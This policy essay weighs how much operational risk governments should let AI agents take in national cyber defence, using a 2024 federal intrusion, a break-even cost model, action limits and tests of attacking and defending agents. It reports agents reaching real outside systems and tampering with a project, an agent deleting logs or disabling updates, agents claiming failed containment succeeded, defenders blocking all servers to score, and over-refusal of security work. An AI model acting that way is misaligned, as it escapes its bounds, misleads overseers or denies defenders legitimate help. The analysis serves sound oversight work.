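# How much risk governments should accept from AI in national cyber defence, and who should decide

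## What governments can hand to AI in cyber security, and what the choice involves

National cyber defence protects the computer systems that a government runs, and those a country cannot do without, such as its power grid and hospitals, from people who break in to steal information or do damage. Programs have done part of this work for decades. Mail filters delete suspect messages and antivirus programs lock away suspect files without asking anyone. Governments now have to decide what to hand to a more capable kind of program, the AI agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. An agent can read an alarm, search the records for its cause, disconnect the machine that seems to be infected and install a fix. Delegation means letting an AI system take a security action without a person approving that particular action.

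Attackers have the same technology. In December 2026, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If attacks get faster, some will succeed while the defence waits for a person's approval. But an agent that acts on live systems without waiting can shut down the services it is there to protect.

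### One intrusion, decision by decision

In the summer of 2024, intruders spent three weeks inside the network of a large US federal agency before its staff noticed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees cyber security for civilian federal agencies, investigated and published an account without naming the agency.

The intruders got in through GeoServer, a program for publishing maps, which the agency ran on servers open to the internet. On 30 June a flaw became public that let anyone run commands on such a server without logging in. The agency then had to decide how soon to install the patch, the software update that fixes the flaw. Security staff use "remediation" to mean removing a weakness, usually by installing a patch or changing a setting. Patches sometimes break things, so many organisations test them first and wait for a quiet hour to install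 them. On 11 July, before the agency had patched the flaw, the intruders got into one GeoServer. Four days later CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of weaknesses that attackers already exploit, which obliges civilian agencies to fix them by a set date. On 24 July, before that deadline had passed, the intruders entered a second GeoServer the same way.

Meanwhile the agency had missed a chance to catch the intruders. On 15 July its detection software, which watches individual machines for signs of attack, raised an alert on the first server about a tool the intruders were using to relay traffic to their own computer. Somebody has to judge whether an alert like that is real or one of the many false alarms, but nobody at the agency saw this one. The intruders had by then reached a web server that had no detection software, and they went on to scan the network, guess passwords and break into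 a database server.

On 31 July, the software there flagged a suspicious file, and this time the security staff acted. They isolated the server. This is a form of containment, which means cutting off a machine, account or connection to stop an intrusion from spreading. Isolating a database server also stops every application that reads from it. The intruders had also taken over accounts that web services ran under, and blocking such an account can shut out the service along with the intruder. The most drastic measure is to take the whole service off the internet, which closes the intruders' way in but leaves the public without the maps.

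The agency still had decisions to make after containment. It asked CISA for help, but the agency's change control board, the internal committee that approves system changes, had to agree before CISA could install its detection tools. The agency's response plan had no procedure for giving outsiders access, and staff had not rehearsed the plan for a long time.

CISA listed no data theft among the intruders' techniques. Nevada's state government fared worse in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. An employee mistakenly downloaded malicious software in May, but the state didn't discover the attack until August. By then it was dealing with ransomware, which locks up data so that the attacker can demand payment. Fully restoring services took nearly a month.

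An AI agent could have made any of the decisions in the federal case, but it would have needed very different powers for each. Reading the alert of 15 July would have needed no authority over the network, while patching the map servers in the first days of July would have needed permission to change a public service. Even a very capable agent would probably have seen little on the web server, because no detection software was running there.

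### Degrees of delegation

Between leaving everything to people and leaving everything to a machine there are several arrangements in use or under discussion:

1. The AI summarises. It condenses reports about current attackers for human analysts. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, recommends starting with low-risk uses of this kind, as Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported.
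2. The AI recommends. It proposes isolating the database server, and a human responder reviews the proposal and carries it out or drops it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from Australia's central cyber agency, lists such proposals as a use for uncertain cases.
3. The AI acts after approval. It prepares to roll a damaged system back to last week's copy, and does so once a person agrees. This is a human in the loop: a person must approve each action before it happens.
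4. The AI acts while a person watches. During several simultaneous incidents it runs the standard response to each at machine speed, isolating laptops and resetting passwords, while an analyst follows on a screen and can halt it. This is a human on the loop.
5. The AI acts alone. It finds the GeoServer flaw at night and patches both servers, and the staff learn of it in the morning. The NCSC is working towards something like this with Cyber Shield, a planned system of agents to discover and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The agents would work within parameters that their owners, government bodies or regulators set, Computer Weekly reported. Chismon concedes that nobody has yet solved the problem of making autonomous defensive action safe enough to deploy.

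Delegation in the strict sense begins when a person stops approving each action and starts monitoring the system instead. Writers do not label these arrangements consistently. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), for instance, uses "human in the loop" to describe agents that carry out defined tasks by themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional situations. A minister who took the phrase to mean that a person approves every action would be agreeing to much more delegation than intended.

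An agent also differs from the automation that security teams already use. Ordinary automation answers a fixed signal with a fixed response that somebody approved beforehand. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a Canadian policy paper, explains that an agent weighs the circumstances and chooses among several permitted responses. Whoever authorises an agent is therefore authorising a range of behaviour without knowing what the agent will do in a given case. The usual answer is to set pre-authorised limits, which means that an accountable person decides in advance what class of actions an AI system may take by itself. An agency might let an agent isolate staff laptops at any hour but forbid it to touch the payroll server.

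Most real deployments still leave the software little freedom, particularly in critical infrastructure, according to the same paper. Sellers can obscure this by calling merely automated tools "autonomous", and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) warns that organisations which buy them may then cut back human supervision when they need it. Automated systems tend to fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and attackers look for those situations.

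How dangerous an arrangement is depends on more than its position on this scale. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, an earlier report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also took into account the range of tasks an agent can perform and the boundaries within which it operates. An agent that acts alone on one test server may pose less risk than one that only makes recommendations to a tired analyst who approves them all.

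### Acting wrongly and acting too late

A wrongful action is a defensive action that disrupts a legitimate system or user. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN that staff use to reach their office network from outside, and a firewall rule that breaks some business function. In a company, the disruption mostly harms staff and customers, but in a government it may harm claimants waiting for a payment or patients whose records will not open, and they have no other supplier to turn to. Even good evidence can mislead defenders. When CISA published the internet addresses that the 2024 intruders had used, it warned that some might also belong to legitimate activity and that defenders should investigate before blocking them.

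AI agents can also go wrong in ways of their own. The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe examples in separate guidance on agents. In one scenario, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. In another, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install a fix and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the necessary permissions and deletes the record of who has been on the network.

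The harm from a wrongful action depends a great deal on its reversibility, meaning how quickly and completely someone can undo it. Staff can reconnect an isolated laptop within minutes, but they can't restore deleted logs unless there is a copy. The harm is also greater in a correlated failure, when the same error occurs in many places at once because they all use the same system. If forty departments use the same agent, one misjudgement can take down the same service in all forty, and the staff who would normally help a neighbouring department are busy with their own outage.

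Acting too late harms different people, or harms the same people in a different way. In Nevada, residents could not get driving licences, employers could not run background checks, and the state sent workers home on paid leave. Insurance covered the recovery costs of at least $1.5 million. When intruders steal records without disrupting services, they harm the people named in those records, who may not find out for years.

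Defenders are more likely to be blamed for a wrongful action than for acting too late. Chismon observed that some company directors see little difference between an outage caused by an intruder and one caused by the firm's own defenders, except that they can phone the defenders and shout at them. When action comes too late, there is often nobody to blame, and the federal agency was within the rules on the day of the second break-in. Staff in that position would probably lean towards waiting, even when waiting does more harm.

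Defenders also get poor feedback. An attacker's program either gets in or fails, so an attacking AI system can check whether it has succeeded. Defence, by contrast, often has no clear state of success, as Chismon argues. A team that isolates a server on thin evidence, and then sees no attack, may never learn whether it stopped one. Formal models can quantify the trade-off between acting needlessly and missing an attack, but somebody still has to decide how much an hour without the service matters, and to whom.

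### The parties

The ministry, agency or state government that owns a system knows which of its servers can go down during a working day. It also usually supplies the risk owner, the named person or body that formally accepts a risk and answers for the result.

The central cyber agency (CISA, the NCSC, the Australian Signals Directorate) sees attacks across the whole government and advises everyone. Sometimes it can also issue binding requirements, as CISA does with its patching deadlines. It acts on the authority of the president in the United States and of ministers in Britain and Australia. For example, the president's Executive Order 14028 directed the Department of Homeland Security to have CISA draw up standard procedures for civilian agencies, and CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) set them out. Legislatures grant the powers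 and the money, and courts may rule afterwards on whether an action was lawful and who pays for the damage.

Private companies run much of the critical infrastructure in many countries. Their failures can become national emergencies, but the companies own the networks, so a government that wants an AI agent to patch a power company's systems has to persuade the company or compel it by law.

The AI supplier is the newest of the parties. It knows the most about how its model fails, and if it hosts the model, it can change how every customer's agent behaves with one update. The Australian Signals Directorate tells buyers to ask suppliers who is accountable when the AI makes an error, and what controls exist to restrict the AI or switch it off. The directorate says the human defender should remain accountable for outcomes. The defender would then be accountable for a product whose inner workings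 only the supplier can examine.

### How much risk, and who decides

How much risk a government will accept and who applies that decision are separate questions. A government can set a limit on risk without deciding who will apply it during an overnight incident, or name a decision-maker without saying how much disruption is tolerable. The first question is about risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk an organisation has decided to bear to reach its aims. The second is about authority, and legal powers settle only part of it.

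In practice, how much risk a government accepts and who decides affect each other, because the parties stand to lose different things. A department that owns a benefits system will answer to the public for an outage, so it has reason to keep a person in the loop. A central agency watching the same intruders move through ten departments has reason to want all ten to isolate machines at once, and it would not have to answer for the missed payments. The supplier may lose a contract. The claimants, who lose most directly, have no part in the decision. Moving the decision from one of these bodies to another is likely to change how much risk the government takes, even if the written policy stays the same.

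The department that bears the loss knows its own systems but may know little about the attackers or the model, so giving it the decision does not fully solve this problem. In 2024 the agency's change control board was the proper body to protect the agency from careless changes, but its procedure delayed the investigators the agency had asked for help.

### One's own network and other people's

The defences discussed so far operate inside a network whose owner has agreed to them, but an agency could also act on somebody else's system. The 2024 intruders worked from a virtual server rented from a commercial cloud provider. If the agency had blocked traffic to that server, it would have changed only its own network. Breaking into the server to disable it would have meant attacking the provider's property, possibly in another country and possibly on hardware that other customers shared. The law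 on the use of force, self-defence, intervention and sovereignty would then be relevant. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, finds that the core legal issues are much the same for autonomous capabilities as for other cyber operations.

A government that delegates only internal defence to AI agents also needs technical barriers to keep them inside its own systems, because its intention to keep them there may not be enough. In a government-backed British safety assessment in July 2026, researchers counted 19 instances, over 10 test runs, in which AI agents took actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to tamper with an open-source software project, whose code anyone may use. The attempt failed,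 and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached outside systems during security tests that summer, Martin reported, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

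## Models for setting how much risk to accept

When an alert comes in about a server, defenders can isolate it at once or leave it running while a person checks. A short calculation can compare the expected harm from each choice. It also shows what a government would need to know before handing the choice to an AI agent.

### The basic rule

Five quantities go into the calculation:

- p is the chance that the alert is real.
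- L is the loss if the attack completes.
- T is the number of minutes a human review takes.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which attacks complete, per minute.
- C is the cost of a wrongful action.

Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes and that isolating a server always stops the attack. The alert is false with probability 1 − p, in which case acting at once causes a loss of C and waiting causes none. The expected loss from acting at once, meaning the average over many similar alerts, is therefore (1 − p)·C.

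With probability p the alert is real. Acting at once then stops the attack, but waiting gives it T minutes to finish. If attacks complete at a constant rate λ, the chance that one is still unfinished after T minutes is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p·L·(1 − e^(−λT)), and the defence should act at once when

p·L·(1 − e^(−λT)) > (1 − p)·C

Neither side of the comparison includes the disruption from isolating a server that really is under attack, because the defence would isolate that server after the review anyway.

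Take p = 0.3, L = £2 million, T = 30 and λ = 1/60, which means that attacks take an hour on average. The chance that an attack finishes during the review is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, and waiting costs about £236,000 in expectation. Whether that is too much depends on what the defence would be shutting down:

| | Office server | Power-grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful action (C) | £50,000 | £5 million |
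| Expected cost of waiting | £236,000 | £236,000 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | £35,000 | £3.5 million |
| Better choice when p = 0.3 | Act | Wait |
| Break-even p | 6% | 86% |

The break-even p, at which the two choices have the same expected loss, is C / (C + L·(1 − e^(−λT))). An agent should isolate the office server even if the alert is probably false, but it should isolate the grid controller only if the alert is almost certainly real.

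All these figures are illustrative, and the grid result is sensitive to the assumed loss, L. The table uses £2 million for both machines, but an attacker who took over a grid controller could do far more damage. If L were above about £30 million and p stayed at 0.3, the rule would favour acting at once on the grid too. So the model doesn't show that the most important systems always need a person in the loop. The office server result depends on how long review takes, and waiting would be the better choice if a person could check the server in under four minutes.

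The constant rate is a strong assumption. If every attack took exactly an hour, a half-hour review would always finish in time, and if every attack took twenty minutes, it would always finish too late. Records of attack speed on live networks can help, but the defender needs to know how many attacks finish within the time a review takes, not just the average attack time.

### When the reviewer or the agent fails

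Reviewers make mistakes. If they dismiss 20% of real attacks, which then run to completion, and wrongly confirm 10% of false alarms, both errors make review less useful and strengthen the case for acting at once. The break-even p falls from 6% to about 4% for the office server and from 86% to 81% for the grid controller. Even with these error rates, review is still well worth having on the grid.

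A reviewer is not always available. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt rules for self-driving cars to AI agents in cyber defence. They propose measuring human oversight as the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time, estimated from records such as how fast staff acknowledged past alerts. In the example, if one alert in five waited eight hours for a qualified reviewer, the expected cost of waiting would rise from £236,000 to about £309,000.

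A reviewer may also repeat an AI system's mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that people who see the system's verdict before forming their own are no longer an independent check on it, and proposes that they record their own judgement first. Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions to review, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than approving every action beforehand, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

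Acting at once can also fail. Language models refuse some legitimate security work because it resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates of 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems harder to break into. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail and still report that it has finished the job. In the worked example, waiting lets 39% of real attacks finish. If an agent's containment silently failed in more than 39% of attacks, acting at once would be worse than waiting, even if wrongful actions did no harm. The reported refusal rates come from models answering people's requests, and may differ for agents and newer models. A separate program that checks whether the server is offline would remove much of the danger.

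### False alarms, including the ones attackers provoke

The rule also relies on the agent's estimates of p being well calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 alerts it rates at 30% turn out to be real. Calibration hardly matters for the office server, because the agent could overstate p almost fivefold and still be right to act.

An agent has much less room for error with the grid controller. Suppose it gives a class of alerts a 90% chance of being real when only 80% are. It would act, at an expected cost of £1 million, to avoid an expected loss of about £630,000. To detect this error, somebody would have to check whether scores of similar alerts were real, and a grid controller may never produce that many. The agent's estimates therefore need to be most accurate where there is too little evidence to check them.

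Harmless activity can look very much like an attack. *PocketAgents* (2026) gives the example of network traffic that resembles an intruder sending orders to an infected machine but could equally come from update services, monitoring tools or antivirus software. Kang and colleagues describe an agent that sees a server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does, and cuts the server off. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service. For the same alert, p might be 90% on an ordinary day and close to zero during a migration. The agent can distinguish the two cases only if somebody has given it the migration schedule.

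Simulation doesn't fully solve this. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, points out that popular training simulators assume complete information about the network. Defenders of real networks get partial, noisy and often late information. An agent that is well calibrated in the simulator could therefore be badly calibrated on a ministry's network.

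Attackers can make this worse by creating false alarms. Suppose a network produces 100 alerts a day, of which 30 are real, and an attacker adds 400 fakes that the agent can't tell apart from the rest. Only 30 in 500 alerts are then real, so p falls to 6%, the point at which isolating an office server stops being worthwhile. If the agent still assumes 30%, the fakes alone could cause £20 million of disruption in a day without the attacker breaking into anything. If the alerts go to people instead, the queue grows and a real attack has longer to finish.

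*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), warns that skilled attackers can manipulate an AI system's inputs to produce wrong decisions of their choosing. An agent could also do damage by overreacting to threats that do not exist, according to the report.

One defence is to limit how much an agent can do before a person reviews its actions. Ghanem suggests blocks that expire automatically and limits on how often the agent can impose them. If an agent could isolate at most five office servers an hour, an attacker could provoke no more than £250,000 of disruption in that hour. But an attacker who used up the five isolations with fake attacks could then attack a sixth server without the agent responding. A cap therefore needs an alarm to alert a person when the agent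 reaches it.

### One agent on a thousand networks

Suppose 1,000 government offices each use an agent that has a 1% chance, on any given day, of wrongly isolating a server, and that each day without the server costs £50,000. On average, ten offices would lose a server each day. If the errors are independent, more than 20 offices would lose a server on the same day less than once a year, and the government could budget for the losses.

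If the errors are correlated, many happen on the same day. In the extreme case, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the hundredth day all 1,000 offices lose a server. The average is still ten a day, but if the government's technicians can restore only 50 servers a day, the last offices wait 20 days and the total cost is about £525 million. This raises the average cost of a false alarm from £50,000 to £525,000 per server, and the break-even p from 6% to 40%. With p at 0.3, the rule now favours waiting. An office could not discover this from its own records alone.

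Correlated failure also affects missed attacks. If one agent misses an intrusion technique, a thousand networks may be open to it at once, so L rises along with C. Putting people back in the loop everywhere therefore wouldn't obviously solve the problem. Releasing updates to a few offices first, or using different systems in different places, may help more.

Using a second AI system to check the first gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest when both tend to fail in the same situations. Ghanem shows why with a model from older work on software reliability. The share of cases in which an error goes undetected equals the first system's average error rate multiplied by the second's average miss rate, plus the covariance, which measures how far the two tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of cases and its checker would miss errors in 10% of cases.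 Errors go undetected in 1% of cases if the failures are unrelated, but in 10% if both systems fail in the same difficult cases, because the checker then catches none of the agent's errors.

Ghanem cites two recent experiments that suggest AI-written programs do not fail independently. In one, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents produce 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed together. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, voting among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Both experiments tested written code, and Ghanem says the wider claim, that AI systems built on shared foundations fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis. The possibility gives governments reason to measure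 joint failures directly, because two suppliers may have trained their models on much of the same public code, and buying from both does not guarantee independence.

### Moving the human decision earlier

Nobody can work through these estimates during an attack, but an official can settle most of them beforehand. For each kind of machine and each kind of action, the official can estimate L, C, T and λ and calculate the break-even p. When an alert comes in, the agent then has to estimate only p. This is how pre-authorised limits move the human decision earlier.

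Lohn and colleagues reached a similar position after interviewing 23 experts. They argue that an agent that must wait for approval at every step loses its speed advantage, so it needs some authorisation in advance. They suggest matching the degree of autonomy to the complexity of the action and the harm an error would cause. The limits might also change with the level of threat, as the US military's DEFCON readiness levels do, and some actions might always require a person. They also point out that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act. The report found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023. It concentrated on agents that learn by trial and error in simulated networks, but its reasoning about authority applies just as well to agents built on language models.

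Ghanem calls the limits an "action envelope", which only people can change. Inside the envelope, the agent acts at full speed and people audit it afterwards. Actions outside it wait for approval, so the agent can't take any that are too urgent to wait. Whether an action falls inside depends on five criteria: how much harm it would do if it were wrong, how easily someone can undo it, how the time available compares with the time a review takes, whether an independent check exists, and how far an attacker can influence the inputs. For example, an agent could rank alerts by itself, but it would need approval to isolate a working server unless the organisation had tested its automatic restoration.

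Kang and colleagues give an example of a company that limits its agent by machine, time, data sensitivity and type of action. The agent may isolate test machines, but it needs approval from two people to touch a service that customers use. During maintenance or a migration it can only make recommendations, and it may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. In an emergency, it may temporarily isolate a machine that is normally off limits if there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh proof that the relevant systems are trustworthy. A government would probably want a similar exception, but it would have to guard it closely, since an attacker who could fake the evidence could widen the agent's powers.

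An agent's limits can fail if they leave out relevant information. When Kang and colleagues apply their scheme to the mistaken ransomware alarm, the logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time, and the rollback works. The customers still lose the service because nobody had entered the migration in the agent's limits. The researchers did this exercise on paper and assigned the outcomes to show how an audit would run.

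Software can enforce limits of this kind. In *PocketAgents*, each agent has a file listing what it may do, and a separate program checks every proposed action before carrying it out. Of 18 complete runs, 13 ended in containment. In the other five, the agent either produced a malformed report, which the program rejected, or validly decided to do nothing. A check like this can stop an agent from exceeding its powers, but it can't test whether those powers are sensible.

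*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable humans should decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which nobody may delegate, and should revisit those decisions as conditions change. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* similarly proposes explicit thresholds at which an agent must call in a person.

Developers already limit defensive agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 85.7% of defensive systems could carry out at least some actions by themselves, compared with all of the offensive ones, and that the defensive systems mostly kept to lower-risk tasks. It attributes the gap partly to differences in how much risk is acceptable. A government would add a record of who chose the limits and why.

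An official who approves the limits months in advance doesn't know what will be happening on the network when the system acts, and a single approval may cover thousands of actions. Approving the limits is therefore a much more serious decision than approving any one action under them.

### Is reversibility the right boundary?

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". The basic rule supports this up to a point, because that cost grows until someone reverses the error. Suppose isolating a server costs £500 a minute in lost work. If the agent acts first and a person reviews the case within 30 minutes, a false alarm costs at most £15,000 and the break-even p is below 2%. If nobody reviews it for 16 hours, the false alarm costs £480,000 and the break-even p is 38%. So the agent can act at once and leave the lasting decision to a person,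 as long as that person reviews the case promptly. *Accountable partial understanding* similarly recommends that the machine contain the threat quickly and temporarily, and that a person confirm any persistent change first.

However, undoing an action does not always undo its effects. An engineer might reconnect a grid controller in seconds, but if disconnecting it has already caused a power cut, reconnecting it will not help a patient whose ventilator stopped. Ghanem accepts that systems which control physical equipment need separate treatment, because reversal is often impossible there. These are among the systems governments most want to protect.

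An action considered reversible may also be hard to undo in practice. Kang and colleagues would require organisations to rehearse each rollback against a time limit, and would suspend the agent's authority if the rehearsal failed or ran over. Even actions that can be undone may cause serious disruption at scale. Resetting one employee's password is a nuisance, but resetting every password in a ministry on the same morning could close it for the day.

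The most serious difficulty with a limit based purely on reversibility is that the harm from inaction can also be irreversible. On the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable. Lohn and colleagues recount that engineers had analysed it within hours, yet it was still disabling computers in Ukraine a month into the war. If the only way to stop such a program were to shut down a site that would take a week to restart, the limit would forbid an AI agent to do so on its own. By the time a person had approved the shutdown, the program might already have done most of its damage.

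None of Ghanem's five criteria directly measures L, the damage the attack would do if the defence did not act, and I think that is the main weakness of using reversibility as the boundary.

Ghanem's detailed rules let a machine take an action that is hard to undo when there is no time for a review, if an independent check can verify the action. Reversibility is a good boundary for office laptops, where the harm from disconnecting a machine mostly ends when somebody reconnects it. But the owner of a hospital or a power station has to compare the lasting harm from acting with the lasting harm from waiting.

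### Why the inputs are hard to get

To use the rule, a government would need to know how often its agents are right, how long its reviewers take and how much its outages cost. It can get many of these figures only by running agents on real networks, and a cautious government won't do that until it has the figures.

Dotterrer and colleagues at West Point describe a larger version of this trap, which they call the "control deficit". Agents have technical weaknesses and their reasoning is hard to inspect, so operators don't trust them and organisations put off using them. Without experience of using agents, officials write rules that are too strict or too loose, or write none. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the same technology without waiting for rules, which pressures defenders to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the weaknesses. The researchers conclude that working on any one of these problems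 alone will not be enough.

Their account comes from three months of weekly discussions among experts at a US military institute and a literature review. It plausibly explains how the problems connect, but doesn't measure how strongly. There seem to be ways to loosen the trap. Kang and colleagues call for evidence from "shadow mode", in which an agent decides what it would do but doesn't do it. Staff can compare its choices with what they later learn about each alert to estimate p without risking an outage. Shadow mode can't show how attackers would behave once they knew the agent could really act, or how much harm a wrongful action would do. Giving the agent authority over a few actions that would do little harm if wrong would provide some evidence on both.

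### Whose losses count

Some of the inputs depend on whose losses are counted, which even perfect measurements can't settle. Suppose the department that owns the server in the office example bears only £200,000 of the £2 million loss, and the rest falls on people whose records the attacker steals. If the department counts only its own losses, its break-even p is about 39%, so it will wait when p is 30%. If it counts everybody's, the break-even is 6% and it should act. A central agency that ignored the cost of outages would make the opposite error, acting when it should wait.

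Lohn and colleagues note that some people regard cyber defence as a public good, since an attack on one system can spread to others. They also found in 2023 that companies, rather than policymakers, were setting the level of autonomy. Companies have little commercial reason to consider losses to third parties.

The rule also takes no account of how losses are spread over time. It treats a 1% chance of losing £50 million as equal to a certain loss of £500,000. A government might reasonably prefer the certain loss, particularly if the £50 million would mean every benefits office closing on the same day. It could express that preference, which is part of its risk appetite, as a limit on how many systems an agent may take offline at once, whatever the expected costs.

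The published frameworks leave such judgements to people. In Ghanem's framework, the accountable owner decides what counts as "low" or "high" on each criterion, and policymakers set the weights in Kang and colleagues' formula for accountability after an incident.

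## Tests of AI systems as attackers and defenders

Researchers can measure some of these inputs on a cyber range, a practice network of virtual machines that they can attack, break and restore. A test of an attacking agent gives an idea of how far an intrusion could get without a human hacker. A test of a defending agent can show how often it stops an attack. It can also show how much legitimate work the agent disrupts, but many researchers don't measure this.

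### How far attacking agents get

In spring 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished the exercise, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

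Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure doesn't show that industrial systems are harder to attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

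Both networks were small and had no defenders, the attacker started with internal access, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network, and it planned new ranges with live monitoring and incident response to find out. The published results are also in steps rather than minutes, so they don't give λ, the rate at which attacks complete.

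The tests do suggest that any estimate of λ would soon be out of date. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. The test set contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and both models complete nearly all of them, so it can no longer measure the strongest models well. A government that bases an agent's limits on the speed of attacks would probably have to revise those limits several times a year.

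### Finding and fixing flaws in software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for defensive AI, and held the final in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find flaws in open-source programs and write patches without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, explains that systems scored points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, and that speed and accuracy also counted. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis so far.

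The AIxCC organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA, the teams together found 54 and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average and spending about $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives success rates of 77% for finding flaws and 61% for patching them, while another DARPA account gives 86% and 68%. The higher rates fit a total of 63, and *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, gives 63 as the number of challenges. On either count, the teams patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found. These results combine all the teams' work, so a government that bought one team's system should expect a lower success rate.

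The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs, and none for the six real flaws in C, the language of much of the older software that operating systems and network equipment depend on. In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, finalists found another 83 flaws in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The contest only partly measured harm to legitimate users. A patch had to be correct to score, which should have penalised fixes that broke the program. But no team installed a patch on a live service, where a bad patch could cause an outage.

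A little evidence comes from systems closer to live use. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for wrong settings in a staging copy of their research platform, which is used to try out changes. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The models worked alongside staff on a copy, so the exercise could not show what an agent acting alone would do to a live service. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, is a similar case study of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence.

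### Why containment is harder to score

When a test uses a planted flaw, the examiner already knows what the flaw is. The examiner can run the same attack on the program before and after the patch, then run the program's ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. A bad patch can be discarded without affecting anyone outside the test.

Containment has no answer key of this kind. Whether it was right to isolate a server depends on what the intruder would have done next and on who needed the server at the time. The intruder also reacts, so a defence that works in one run may fail in the next. Testers also have to simulate ordinary users on the network, because otherwise the test can't show whether the agent wrongly acts against them.

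Rare errors take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent wrongly isolates a server on fewer than 1% of days, an examiner would need to watch it for about 300 days of ordinary activity and see no such error. No published test of containment has covered nearly that many days.

Some researchers test only how well AI agents investigate an intrusion. In *SecRespond* (2026), agents examine a copy of a disk from a hacked machine, then write a report on what happened and how to repair the damage. Another AI model grades the reports. This is useful evidence about analysis, but the agents don't try to contain the intrusion, so the test can't measure how much disruption they would cause by doing so.

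### Agents that act during an attack

*PocketAgents* tested real containment in 18 runs, although the agent could only block network connections. In the 13 successful runs, the agent blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first instructions, and the infection stayed on one machine. In the other five, the infection spread to seven machines and the attacker stole four files. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its runs, but the older GPT-4o mini succeeded in only two of six.

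These times exclude detection, because timing started after another program had raised the alarm. The agents blocked only the attacker's connection, even in one run where harmless monitoring traffic was going to the same address. However, every run contained an attack, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often the agents would wrongly block something on an ordinary day.

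A larger set of tests put AI on both sides. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack several networks, first without AI defenders and then against them. Many of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind one of the two defending models, and others work for a supplier of cyber ranges. On the two simplest networks, the researchers counted how many "flags", or planted targets, the attacker captured in an hour. Without AI defenders, it captured all 6 on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger. When AI defenders covered every machine, it captured none, and in one session the defence cost $1.31.

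The defenders on the larger network achieved this by setting every machine's firewall to refuse connections, "rendering every server unreachable". The researchers counted flags but did not measure whether anyone could still use the servers, so the defenders lost no points for blocking all access.

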